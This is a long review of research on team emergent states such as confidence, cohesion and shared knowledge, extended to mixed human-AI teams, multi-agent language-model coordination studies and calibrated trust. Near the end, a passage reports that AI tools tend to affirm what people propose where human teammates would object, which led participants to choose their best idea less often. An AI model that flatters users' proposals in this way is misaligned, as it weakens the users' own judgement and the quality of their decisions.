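Sixty per cent of any deviation in confidence or performance carries over to the next exercise. Each also affects the other, with coefficients of 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose an encouraging speech raises the crew's confidence by 1 but does not directly change its performance.

| After exercise | S | P | S without cross-effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
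| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The speech improves performance, and better performance sustains some of the confidence. After three exercises, about a third of the original boost remains, compared with about a fifth if performance had no effect on confidence. With these numbers, the loop slows the fading but doesn't stop it, and after ten exercises S is only 0.09.

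For a boost to grow, the cross-effects must replace more than what confidence and performance lose. Each loses 40 per cent of its deviation per exercise. If we write b for the effect of performance on confidence and d for the effect of confidence on performance, the two hold steady when

0.4S = bP and 0.4P = dS

Multiplying the equations gives bd = 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so a self-amplifying spiral occurs only if the product of the cross-effects is more than 0.16. In the example, the product is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the cross-effects were 0.5 and 0.4, their product would be 0.20, and confidence and performance would both grow by about 5 per cent per exercise after an initial dip.

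The same equations describe a loss of confidence if S starts at −1. A crew that has had one bad day should recover gradually unless the cross-effects are strong. Even a true spiral must eventually stop, because the crew cannot save or lose more than twelve houses. A spiral may also end because a leader steps in, or because an overconfident crew becomes careless and fails.

Finding that a state and performance affect each other therefore doesn't prove that there is a spiral. Researchers would also need to know how quickly each returns to normal and how these effects change over time. If the effects weaken with experience, as Braun and colleagues found, a spiral may stop by itself. If the effect of cohesion on performance grows, as it did in the ten-week simulation, a loop that fades at first could later amplify itself.

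The example also suggests why studies that survey teams at different intervals may disagree. A researcher who surveyed the crew after every exercise would find cross-effects of 0.3 and 0.2. One who surveyed it after every tenth exercise would find only 0.11 and 0.08, because most of the influence would have faded between surveys, and might conclude that confidence hardly matters.

### Cohesive teams that improved less

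*There Is Light and There Is Darkness* (2019) reports a result that seems to contradict the ten-week simulation. The researchers followed 158 teams of company employees or students through a five-week business game. They measured cohesion at the end of the first week and coordination every week, and they used the share price of each team's simulated company to measure performance. They expected the more cohesive teams to improve faster.

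For each extra point of initial cohesion on a seven-point scale, the weekly change in coordination was 0.07 points lower. Teams whose coordination improved less also had smaller performance gains (an effect of 3.22). Multiplying the two effects gives −0.07 × 3.22 ≈ −0.23, so each extra point of cohesion went with a performance gain about 0.23 smaller, roughly half the average gain of 0.43 over the five weeks. Cohesion had no significant effect on performance growth except through coordination.

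The researchers suggest that members of very cohesive teams may avoid questioning one another and stick to a poor plan. They recommend starting with an average level of cohesion rather than the highest possible. Their explanation resembles Janis's argument about groupthink, but they did not measure whether members kept their doubts to themselves.

The teams' starting points may explain the result better. Cohesive teams were also better coordinated in the first week, and teams that started out well coordinated tended to improve less. The average coordination rating was already about 5.7 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. The researchers controlled for initial performance and for how well members knew one another, but they did not list initial coordination among their controls.

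The equations from the firefighting example show how this can mislead. Let S now stand for cohesion and P for coordination, and suppose a team starts one point above average on both. Its coordination after one round is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, a fall of 0.2, while an average team's coordination stays the same. Cohesion helped the first team, because with only average cohesion its coordination would have fallen to 0.6. But someone who looked only at change would conclude that cohesion had harmed coordination.

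The study is weak evidence that cohesion harms teams, because a team can improve more slowly than its rivals and still finish ahead of them. The coordination ratings also became less complete, with 60 per cent of individual responses missing by the fifth week. The result is still a reason not to assume that a cohesive start guarantees improvement.

### Building shared knowledge in a simulation

Surveys record how much a team's knowledge has changed between two dates but not how it spread from one member to another. Grand, Braun and colleagues (2016), in *The Dynamics of Team Cognition*, approached this problem in four steps:

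1. They wrote a theory of how members learn information and share it with one another.
2. They turned the theory into a formal model, with explicit rules for these processes.
3. They ran the model on a computer with teams of simulated members and varied how those members processed and shared information.
4. They tested the main results in an experiment with real teams.

The simulated teams built shared knowledge more effectively when members processed information efficiently and contributed information at equal rates. In the experiment, encouraging these processes in human teams also improved their shared knowledge.

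A much simpler model shows why both conditions could matter. Each of three members knows four facts that the others don't, and the team has twelve turns in which a member can state one fact. In one team, everyone gets four turns and states each fact once. In the other, one member takes eight turns and states each of his facts twice, which leaves two turns for each of his teammates. The table shows how many facts all three members can expect to know at the end.

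| | Each listener takes in 70% of what is said | Each listener takes in 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| One member dominates | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Better listening helps both teams, but it helps the team with equal turns more, because in the other team the dominant member's teammates never get to mention four of their facts. Equal turns are not always best in this small model, though. If listeners took in only half of what they heard, the team with the dominant member would do slightly better, with 3.25 facts against 3, because repetition partly compensates for poor listening.

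The advantage of Grand and colleagues' approach is that researchers must specify each step to build a computer model. In a written theory, they can claim that "interaction leads to shared knowledge" without specifying who speaks or what the listener remembers. The experiment supports the model's practical predictions, but it gives less support to the exact rules, because a model with different rules might make the same predictions.

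Researchers can also study sequences of interaction in real teams. Schecter and colleagues (2017) analysed the order of events instead of counting how often members communicated. They found evidence that patterns of interaction matter for how emergent states develop. For example, two crews may each exchange 20 messages but develop different levels of trust if one answers questions at once and the other leaves them until the end.

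### States that act on one another

A change in one of a team's states can affect the others. This is the central idea of *Beyond Separate Emergence*, a 2019 paper by Harvey and colleagues on the climate for learning, which treats psychological safety, cohesion, efficacy and goal orientation (the kind of goals a team chooses to focus on) as one system. A leader who tries to change one state may also change others in unwanted ways. For example, a leader who gives a crew easy exercises to raise its confidence may also leave it with fewer mistakes to discuss, so members get less practice in admitting them.

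Longitudinal studies have linked these states to one another and to performance. Leo and colleagues (2015) found that football teams' confidence fell during a season as conflict increased and cohesion declined. In professional IT teams, Gevers and colleagues (2020) found that growth in shared understanding went with better performance and more potency. Guchait (2016) found that shared mental models and transactive memory were related to how engaged a team was in its work, which was related to its performance and satisfaction.

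A state's influence on a team can also fade. Hobman and Bordia (2006) found that identification with the team at first reduced the conflict that arises when members have different values. Later it no longer did, even though the average level of identification had hardly changed, so a manager who tracked only the average would have missed the shift.

Harvey and colleagues also expect such a system to have inertia. The reason is the same as in the firefighting example, where performance helped confidence last. If members feel safe partly because they like one another, and like one another partly because they feel safe, one unpleasant meeting may do little damage. The same mutual support can make a bad situation hard to improve. If a team's cohesion and confidence are low, a single trust exercise may have little lasting effect, because they will tend to pull trust back down.

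This account is mostly theory. To test it fully, researchers would have to measure several states in the same teams on many occasions, but few studies of states have measured even one of them three times.

### When members depend on one another

Many of the links between states and performance are stronger when members depend more on one another's work. *A Meta-Analysis of Cohesion and Performance* (Gully, Devine and Whitney, 1995) combined 51 results from 46 studies and found that interdependence affected how strongly cohesion was linked to performance. Beal and colleagues later found a similar pattern. The two meta-analyses of team confidence found it for team efficacy, and de Jong and colleagues found it for trust.

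One reason is the structure of the work. Suppose a state such as trust raises the chance that each member does a task correctly from 80 to 90 per cent. If three people work separately, the share of tasks they do correctly rises by the same 10 percentage points. But if a spotter has to report a fire, a commander pass on the report and a driver act on it, the chance that all three succeed rises from 0.8³ to 0.9³, or from about 51 to 73 per cent, which is more than twice the gain.

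Interdependence also gives members more opportunities to hold back. For example, a driver who doesn't trust the spotter slows down the whole crew, whereas a salesperson who works alone can earn a commission without trusting anyone in the office.

Mullen and Copper, however, found no significant difference for cohesion. Meta-analyses also compare different studies, so highly interdependent teams may differ from others in additional ways. Many are sports teams or military crews, which may have clearer goals.

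The conditions that strengthen these links differ between states. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), a meta-analysis, concludes that shared knowledge matters most when a team has few other conditions that support good performance. The correlation with performance was about .35 in teams with little difference in authority and in teams spread across places or times. Members of such teams may have nobody to direct them, or may be unable to see what the others are doing, so they have to rely more on what they already know. De Jong and colleagues found that trust, by contrast, was more strongly linked to performance in teams whose members differed more in authority. A clear hierarchy may therefore reduce a team's need for shared knowledge while increasing its need for trust, since junior members have more to lose if a senior colleague lets them down.

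## Whether a machine can share in a team's state

Suppose the firefighting crew replaces its spotter with an AI system that watches drone footage, reports the wind and recommends where to send the trucks. The commander and the two drivers can each say how much they trust the crew, but it is much less clear whether the AI system trusts anybody. Researchers usually look for an emergent state by asking members what they believe or feel, and they disagree about whether an AI system has beliefs or feelings to report.

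The crew is now a mixed team, in which at least one person and at least one AI system depend on each other's work. In such a team, "the team's trust" can mean three things, and each requires different evidence.

### Three readings of "the team's trust"

On the most cautious view, only the people in a team share its states. Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush, in *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, treat trust in an AI system as a state of the human members, with an average level and a spread. If the commander and one driver rate the AI system at 5 and the other driver rates it at 1, for example, the crew may argue over every recommendation. This approach lets researchers keep their usual questionnaires and indices of agreement, but it leaves out whatever the AI system does with its own information about the crew. Nols and colleagues leave open whether an AI system can contribute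 to a state of the whole team.

A functional reading defines a state by the part it plays. A commander's belief that a driver is unreliable, for example, comes from experience, outlasts the incidents behind it and changes which jobs he gives her. An AI system could store an estimate that she finishes 60 per cent of her tasks on time, and send the other driver first. The estimate plays much the same part as the belief, and engineers can read it from the system's memory. This reading leaves out anything a belief involves besides its effects, such as the commander's annoyance. It is also hard to apply when nobody can find such an estimate in the system.

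On an interactional reading, trust is a pattern in what members do, such as who checks whom and who shares information. This is close to the view of team cognition as an activity, and it means researchers can measure trust the same way in people and machines. But the pattern doesn't show why members act as they do. An AI system that never checks a driver's reports may be relying on her good record, or its designers may not have given it any way to check.

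The three readings can give different results for the same crew. Suppose the people all trust one another and the AI system, but the system has a low estimate of one driver and stops sending her to difficult fires. A survey of the people would find high trust. The stored estimates would reveal a one-sided relation between her and the system, and the log of orders would show that she gets less work but not why. Researchers who report "team trust" in a mixed team therefore need to state which reading they use.

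### Who trusts whom

*AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024) reports that most research covers only a single person's trust in a single AI system. In *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*, Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024) searched for studies of mutual or team trust in mixed teams. They found 186 articles, of which four qualified. Two of the four were experiments, and both measured trust by asking individuals.

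Ulfert and colleagues propose a wider account, in which people and AI systems both trust and are trusted. The trust can be in an individual, a pair of members or the whole team. Their example, a team of two people and two AI systems, contains the following relations.

| Who trusts whom | Number of relations |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 2 |
| Person to AI system | 4 |
| AI system to person | 4 |
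| AI system to AI system | 2 |
| Each member to each of the six pairs | 24 |
| Each member to the team as a whole | 4 |

Half of the 24 relations in the fifth row concern pairs that do not include the member. Ulfert and colleagues include these because people also judge relationships they only observe. A nurse who sees a doctor ignoring the AI system's advice may come to doubt the system, the doctor or the whole team.

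Each relation consists of two beliefs. One is about trustworthiness, which covers ability, benevolence and integrity, as in Mayer and colleagues' model. The other is about the relationship itself ("I trust this driver"). Team trust consists of members' beliefs of both kinds about the team as a whole, and trust in individuals and pairs influences it. The four-member team has 40 relations and therefore 80 beliefs, far more than a questionnaire about "my team" could capture.

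Ulfert and colleagues interpret an AI system's trust functionally. They call it "an artificial construct", a set of variables that the system calculates from direct experience, other members' recommendations and reputation. For example, an AI system on a hospital ward might estimate which nurses are still alert enough after a night shift to do a difficult task.

In practice, the relation from AI system to person may be missing. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) points out that explainable AI often helps the person form a model of the system while the system keeps no model of the person. Newer agents record their users' preferences and infer what they want, but this is not enough for trust. A system may remember that the commander likes short messages but have no estimate of whether her orders are sound.

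It is also unclear how to combine the beliefs of people and machines. Suppose two drivers rate their trust in the commander at 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the AI system puts the chance that his next order is correct at 80 per cent. Converting the percentage to the drivers' scale gives 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, which looks like close agreement. But the drivers' rating may reflect the commander's goodwill as well as his competence, so the match could be a coincidence produced by the conversion. Ulfert and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack a way to compare the two kinds of measure. They offer propositions about how trust first forms, but no data. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Human-AI Team Trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes trust in mixed teams, as opposed to pairs, as still a new subject.

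### Teammate or tool

Some researchers reject the idea that an AI system can be a team member at all. Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people will not accept them as teammates. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances". The committee behind the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defends the word "teammate" with an argument that has roughly four premises:

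1. A team consists of members who depend on one another in pursuing a common goal.
2. An AI system can meet this condition if others depend on its work, it depends on theirs, and it has some autonomy. A soldier's map or helmet does not.
3. Members need not be human, since soldiers have long worked with birds and other animals.
4. Members need not be equal in ability, responsibility or authority.

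Groom and Nass deny the third premise. In their view, animals and machines can assist a team but not belong to it. Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues (2021), in *There is No “AI” in Teams*, call this circular because it makes being human part of the definition of a teammate. That criticism is fair if the definition stands alone, but Groom and Nass also support it by arguing that teamwork requires trust and that machines cannot take part in trust. They hold that both parties to a trusting relationship must understand that losing it would affect them.

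Carter-Browne and colleagues reply that trust has a cognitive side and an emotional one. An AI system cannot have emotional trust, but it can estimate how competent and dependable a teammate is. They add that it can be vulnerable, because it may fail to reach its objective if a teammate does not deliver what it needs. This standard for vulnerability is very easy to meet. A payroll program also fails if nobody enters the hours, and we would not say that it trusts the clerk. An estimate that changes how much the system relies on the clerk is a better candidate for trust, but the system still has nothing to lose in the way a surgeon does. The main disagreement is over whether failing to reach an objective counts as a loss.

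Shneiderman mainly objects to the effects of the word "teammate". He asks whether designers can deliver the perfect teammate or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". Carter-Browne and colleagues answer that an AI system should present itself as a machine and state its limits openly. The National Academies committee concedes that the systems of 2022 fell well short of a good teammate, but finds the idea of an AI teammate useful as a design goal. Neither reply offers evidence that users will lower their expectations when told to, which experiments would need to test.

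Shneiderman also wants people to remain in control, which he thinks "tool" conveys better. But under the fourth premise, control is compatible with teamwork in principle, since a ship's crew is a team even though the captain commands it. His further objection, that AI systems are too inflexible for teamwork, is now much weaker. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that several leading AI companies now offer groups of agents that work together on shared coding tasks.

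The committee's argument succeeds on its own definition of a team, but it doesn't show that a machine can share in a team's states. Search dogs and drones worked alongside rescuers after a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. A drone can do an indispensable job in such a team without sharing its members' confidence or their commitment to one another. An AI system can likewise be a member of a team without sharing in its states.

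Many systems do not even meet the second premise. Schmutz and colleagues think many AI "teammates" in experiments are better described as tools, so results from those experiments may not apply to mixed teams.

### Agents that make their own plans

The AI system in the firefighting crew only reports and recommends. A more autonomous agent might also send the trucks, call for reinforcements and change the plan while the fire spreads. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that such agents add three kinds of uncertainty:

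- **Trajectory:** people cannot know in advance which steps the agent will take.
- **Output:** its explanations and plans may be fluent but poorly supported by evidence.
- **Regime:** the objectives, rules and abilities that govern it can change from one episode to the next.

Uncertainty about the regime matters most for emergent states because these states are slow to change. Suppose the crew has learned over a month that the agent reports every shift in the wind, and then an overnight update makes it report only large ones. The drivers trust the agent just as much in the morning, even though the update has in effect replaced it with a different one. People change too, but Lou and colleagues argue that shared norms and accountability limit how far human teammates depart from what others expect.

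They also argue that agreement about the present situation no longer guarantees coordination. The commander and the agent may both know where the fire is but expect different things to happen next. Lou and colleagues propose measuring "projection congruence", the degree to which a person and an AI system anticipate similar futures and give similar weight to competing goals. Researchers would have to measure not only the human side but also what the AI system registers, how it represents the task and people's intentions, and what it expects.

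The paper does not give a formula for congruence, but a simple one would take the lower of the two parties' probabilities for each possible next step and add these up. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the agent will wait for orders and a 30 per cent chance that it will move a truck. If the agent's own plan gives 40 and 60 per cent, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, where 1 would be perfect congruence. The agent's figures would be hard to obtain, because many large models do not expose their internal states in an interpretable form. The paper is a commentary without new data and discusses one person with one agent, so its extension to larger teams is untested.

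### Teams without people

If only people can hold a team's states, a team made up entirely of AI agents has none. Such a team could have some under the functional and interactional readings.

Engineers have already built something like a functional state. The system in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) has a component called transactive memory, which stores a profile of each agent's abilities and a record of which teams did well on which tasks. The system uses this memory to assign roles. The memory's contents come from the team's work and affect its later work, as the definition of an emergent state requires, although the designers decided in advance to include the memory.

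Agents can store who knows what without acting on it. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) gave teams of language models classic exercises from research on human groups, such as ranking items for survival at sea. The teams did substantially worse than their best member, even when the prompt told them who the expert was. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. On the functional reading, the AI teams had the information but lacked the state, because the information did not help them use the expert's knowledge the way awareness of expertise helps people.

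The interactional reading has produced the most direct tests. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asked when a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. In his game, ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Identical strategies fail because the agents all adjust in the same way. For example, if two agents aiming for 10 both guess 4, are told "too low" and both move to 6, they overshoot and may go back and forth forever. They succeed if one stays at 4 while the other moves to 6.

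Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that members provide jointly but not separately. With two agents, the information their guesses carry about a result divides into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + synergistic

Suppose each of two agents guesses high or low at random, and the pair succeeds only if exactly one guesses high. One agent's guess alone doesn't help predict success, but the two guesses together determine whether the pair succeeds. Together they provide 1 bit of information about success, all of it synergistic.

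Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona, and in the third, they received a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Synergy was higher than in shuffled data in all three conditions. But on one of the two main tests, only about 3.5 per cent of groups reached significance individually, no more than expected by chance, so the evidence comes from pooling many groups. The guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error only when agents were told to think about the others. Riedl describes this as a shift from a collection of individuals to a collective.

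Groups' success rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions. Synergy and redundancy predicted success in combination, but neither did alone, which suggests that agents need both a common direction and different roles.

This pattern belongs to the group and helps predict what the group does next, but calling it trust or cohesion would overstate it. Riedl warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition and also arises in very simple systems. The measure is based on guesses, which are actions, so it describes a process more directly than a state.

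In a follow-up, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. This would exclude many familiar emergent states. If all four members of a crew are equally confident, any one of their ratings gives the same information as the other three, so the information is redundant rather than synergistic. Kozlowski and Klein would still call this shared confidence emergent, by composition. The new criterion suits states in which members contribute different things, such as transactive memory. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that researchers' conclusions depend on which parts, outcome and timescale they choose.

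*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) comes closer to measuring a state, because its test depends on what agents carry over from earlier games. Four agents must combine the answers to four puzzles to escape from a room. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. An agent that submits a wrong combination dies, but if nobody submits a combination, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents run on the same model, and the fourth follows a script that makes it reliable or unreliable. Chen defines trust as how much less the model checks when it remembers earlier games than when it has no memory of them.

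With a reliable partner, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7. When the partner failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 per cent of its later checks at that partner, compared with 7 per cent without memory. But Claude Opus kept spreading its checks over the whole team.

Reliance also depends on the stakes, but Chen keeps the costs and dangers the same with and without memory. She makes no claim about what the models believe, and she ran each model only five times with the reliable partner.

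Her measure shows how agents respond to a teammate, but not that the team has a shared level of trust. The three agents in the test are copies of one model, so they would probably respond alike even if they had never worked together. Their similarity would then be an input to the team, like the common training of a new surgical team. A better test would put different models in one team and track whether their checking becomes more alike as they work together.

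## Trust and cohesion in teams that include a machine

Researchers can ask the people in a mixed team how much they trust its AI system, even if it is unclear what trust would mean for the system itself. They can also ask about cohesion, identification and psychological safety, as in any other team. Human teams whose members trust each other more usually perform better. Trust in an AI system helps only on tasks the system does well, and the same system can be good at one task and poor at another.

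### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the trusted party is on the task. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Lee and See's 2004 research on automation, in which trust follows a system's observed performance rather than a fixed opinion of machines. Overreliance means following an AI system when people would do better without it, and underreliance means ignoring it when they would do better with it. Both are behaviours, so people can rely on a system too much or too little without trusting it too much or too little, as they can with other people.

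Suppose the AI system in the firefighting crew is right 90 per cent of the time about how the wind will turn, but 60 per cent of the time about which house will catch fire next. The commander is right 75 per cent of the time about both. The table shows how many of 200 decisions, 100 of each kind, the commander can expect to get right.

| What the commander does | Wind | Houses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
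| Always follows the AI system | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Never follows it | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Follows it on the wind only | 90 | 75 | 165 |
| Follows it on the houses only | 75 | 60 | 135 |

The AI system is right 75 per cent of the time overall. A commander who trusts it to that degree on everything is right about it on average, but he trusts it too little on the wind and too much on the houses. If he therefore always follows it, he does no better than he would without it. He gains only by treating the two kinds of forecast differently. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) calls a result complementary when it is better than either party could achieve alone, as 165 is here.

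Whether someone relies too much on a machine also depends on how accurate their own judgement is. If the commander were right about the houses only half the time, he should follow the AI system there too, even though it would be wrong in 40 per cent of cases.

In practice, nobody tells the commander these percentages, so he has to estimate them from experience, which takes longer than one might expect. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time has a 19 per cent chance of getting exactly eight of ten forecasts right, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time has a 12 per cent chance. Eight correct forecasts out of ten therefore give him little basis for telling which system he has.

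Explanations do not reliably solve this problem. Chen and colleagues cite research in which explanations failed to help people judge when a system would be right, and sometimes led them to rely on it too much or too little. People may also take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. Observing the system may not be enough either, because people may not notice when it does worse on some tasks than on others.

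### Trusting a machine and trusting a person

In the research that Schmutz and colleagues reviewed in 2024, people generally trusted new human teammates more than new AI teammates, but in chess they trusted an AI system's suggestions more than a person's. This was probably justified, because chess programs are far stronger than human players.

Lower trust may also have been justified in some of the other studies. In a simulated emergency, McNeese and colleagues found that mixed teams performed worst and all-AI teams performed best. The success of the all-AI teams suggests that the agents were competent, so people may have had more reason to doubt the collaboration than to doubt the agents themselves. In a video game, replacing a person with an AI agent led to more coordination failures and less effort from the remaining people, especially in teams with low or medium skill. The AI systems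 in these studies were much weaker than those available in 2026.

The effects of what an AI teammate does are hard to separate from the effects of believing that it is an AI. Schmutz and colleagues describe an interview study in which participants found it difficult to communicate with a teammate they believed was an AI, although all their teammates were people.

In *Would you trust an AI team member?*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) compared human-AI and all-human teams in two experiments, with 247 teams of two and 106 teams of three. These teams had 812 places and 828 people took part, so people seem to have filled the AI teammates' places too. If so, the experiments tested the effect of believing that a teammate is an AI, not the effect of a real AI system's behaviour. This helps isolate prejudice against machines, but it shows little about trust in a system that makes the kinds of mistakes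 machines make.

In the teams of two, people saw an AI teammate as less trustworthy than a human one and so trusted it less. Exploratory analyses also found lower cognitive trust (trust based on evidence of competence) and weaker identification with the team. The results depended on people's roles. According to the news site PsyPost, software developers found a human teammate more trustworthy and more similar to themselves, while for designers the main difference was that they identified slightly less with a team that included an AI. Teams with and without an AI performed equally well.

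In the teams of three, which added a marketing expert, trust did not differ between mixed and all-human teams. Perhaps a second human teammate makes the AI less important to how people see the team. But there were also fewer teams of three, which made a difference harder to detect. If half of the 106 teams were mixed, a 95 per cent interval for the difference would extend about 0.4 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.25 for the 247 teams of two. Both results could therefore be consistent with slightly lower trust in mixed teams.

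In both kinds of three-member team, people who saw a teammate as trustworthy and similar to themselves trusted that teammate more, and those who trusted the teammate more also tended to trust the team more. Georganta and Ulfert therefore recommend emphasising what people and AI teammates have in common. That could raise trust without making the AI more accurate. Some of the features that Schmutz and colleagues list as increasing trust, such as a physical presence, have the same problem. To help people calibrate their trust, a designer would do better to make the system's strengths and weaknesses easier to see, even if this lowers trust in some tasks.

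### A machine as the newcomer

*Unveiling Team Emergent States in the Age of Human-AI Teaming* reports a laboratory experiment on cohesion, identification and psychological safety. Sixty-seven pairs of people worked together for 20 minutes, then for another 20 minutes with a third teammate, either a person or an AI system. The tasks involved creative brainstorming, according to RC Trust (2026), the research centre of one of the study's authors.

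The researchers expected the AI to weaken the team. They based this on social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to. People may find it harder to see a machine as part of their group. As expected, cohesion and identification were lower in teams that received an AI than in teams that received a third person. Participants also identified less with the AI than with their human teammate.

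This comparison does not show that the AI damaged the bond between the two people. Suppose each person's attachment to the other is 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their attachment to the AI is 2. If they rate "the team" by averaging the two, they will give it 3.5. In a team of three people whose attachment to one another is also 5, each member will give a 5. The mixed team appears less cohesive, although its two people are as close as before. To find out whether they had grown apart, researchers would have to ask each person specifically about the other.

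Members' ratings of the team's performance and their trust in the team mediated the differences in cohesion and identification, which suggests that people in mixed teams felt less attached partly because they thought the team was doing less well and trusted it less. The reverse is also possible, because someone who feels little attachment to a team may judge its work more harshly. The experiment controlled which newcomer each pair received, but not how the pair rated their performance or trust.

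Psychological safety did not differ significantly. One possible reason is that people fear embarrassment in front of colleagues who may remember it or influence their careers, and an AI brainstorming partner poses little threat of either kind. With only 67 teams, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference. If the teams were split evenly between conditions, a 95 per cent confidence interval would extend nearly half a standard deviation on either side of the estimate. The result is a reason to doubt that AI teammates have a large effect on psychological safety in short brainstorming sessions. It provides little evidence about workplaces where an AI system records what people say and their manager can read it.

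Cohesion may also depend on how people think of the AI. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues, in *Working With AI*, asked 217 people to imagine working with an AI described as either a tool or a teammate. People who perceived it as a teammate reported more cohesion. But this finding is based on how people perceived the AI, not on which description they read, and people who already feel positive about a team may be more willing to count the AI as a member. Participants were also judging a team they had only imagined.

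Recent work by the psychologist Harris-Watson suggests that calling an AI agent a "teammate" may make people less willing to work with it, according to Purdue University's profile of her, *Teammate or tool?* (2026). She thinks employees may take the label as a sign that the organisation values them less. A firm that wants employees to regard an AI as a teammate may therefore need to make it behave like one before using the label.

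The number of AI teammates could also affect trust and cohesion. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* cites evidence that trust can be lower when people are in the minority. A University of Arizona interview about a study of advertising teams with varying mixes of people and AI agents includes a warning that people may feel outnumbered or divided into "us versus them". Adding a second AI agent to a team of three may therefore have a different effect from adding the first.

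### What happens between the people

An AI teammate can affect how people treat one another. In the 2026 experiment *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, Nixon and colleagues compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team spent 18 minutes in a text chat discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI, named "Clever Lamarr", ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and had a fixed personality.

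The AI talked more than anyone else but contributed the least new information. Students who worked with the AI reacted less to what their human teammate wrote than students in all-human teams did. These students also had a weaker sense of belonging and thought they had less standing in the group. Students felt less valued in teams where the AI took up more of the chat.

Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, accepts these findings for the setting in which the researchers tested them, but points out several limits. The most serious is that the mixed teams had only two people, while the others had three. A student in a mixed team had only one other person to respond to and be accepted by, so she might have felt less belonging even if the AI had said nothing. Teams of two people without an AI and teams of three people with one would have been useful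 comparisons.

The link between the AI's dominance and students' feeling of being valued is also only a correlation, since the researchers did not vary how much the AI talked. Students who had little to say may have left the AI more time to talk. The mixed teams included only three men, and the study had no strong measure of decision quality. Graffius is a consultant who promotes his own framework for human-AI teams, but these criticisms do not depend on it.

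Two randomised experiments by Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026), reported in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, also support the broader claim that AI affects relations between people. Exposure to AI changed how people interacted with one another, including their social cohesion. The effects occurred across different tasks and with AI systems of different quality, so they do not seem to require an AI as talkative as Clever Lamarr.

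Such effects can also be positive. *Human-AI interactions stimulate coordination among co-workers and improve team performance, study finds*, from the University of Kansas, describes an experiment in which teams of three managed a simulated factory. Hall, one of the researchers, says participants discussed the AI's recommendations and built relationships over them.

The difference may lie in the AI's role in the conversation. Clever Lamarr took up turns in a short chat, leaving less room for the students. A factory recommendation gives colleagues something to discuss without taking up turns. If so, a team could have its AI speak less often and keep most of the advice while losing less contact between members. To test this, researchers would need to give teams the same AI and vary only how much it talks.

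### Field experiments on output and emotion

Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, reach a more favourable conclusion about AI at work, but they studied different outcomes. In 2024 they randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants worked remotely during a one-day workshop, and experts rated the ideas without knowing which condition each came from.

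The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each condition and people who worked alone without AI. The emotional measures are changes from before to after the task.

| Condition | Quality | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 | +0.27 | −0.14 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

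One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair improved average quality by about 0.15, but this difference was not statistically significant. However, about 15 per cent of the solutions from pairs with AI were in the top tenth, compared with 5.8 per cent for people who worked alone without AI.

The positive emotions were enthusiasm, energy and excitement, and the negative ones were anxiety, frustration and distress. None of these is trust or cohesion. A person can be excited about a new tool without feeling closer to the colleague using it with them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that the results reflect immediate reactions, not the relationships that develop in a team over time, and that less friction is not always good, because disagreement can improve ideas.

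Another result suggests how this could happen. Everyone produced five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent in the conditions with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tends to affirm what people propose, whereas human teammates object. People with AI still chose better ideas on average, because they had better ideas to choose from.

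Many participants also kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final solutions. They relied heavily on the AI, but not necessarily too heavily, since people with AI produced better work than people who worked alone without it. The results for choosing ideas are better evidence that participants relied on the AI too much at that stage.

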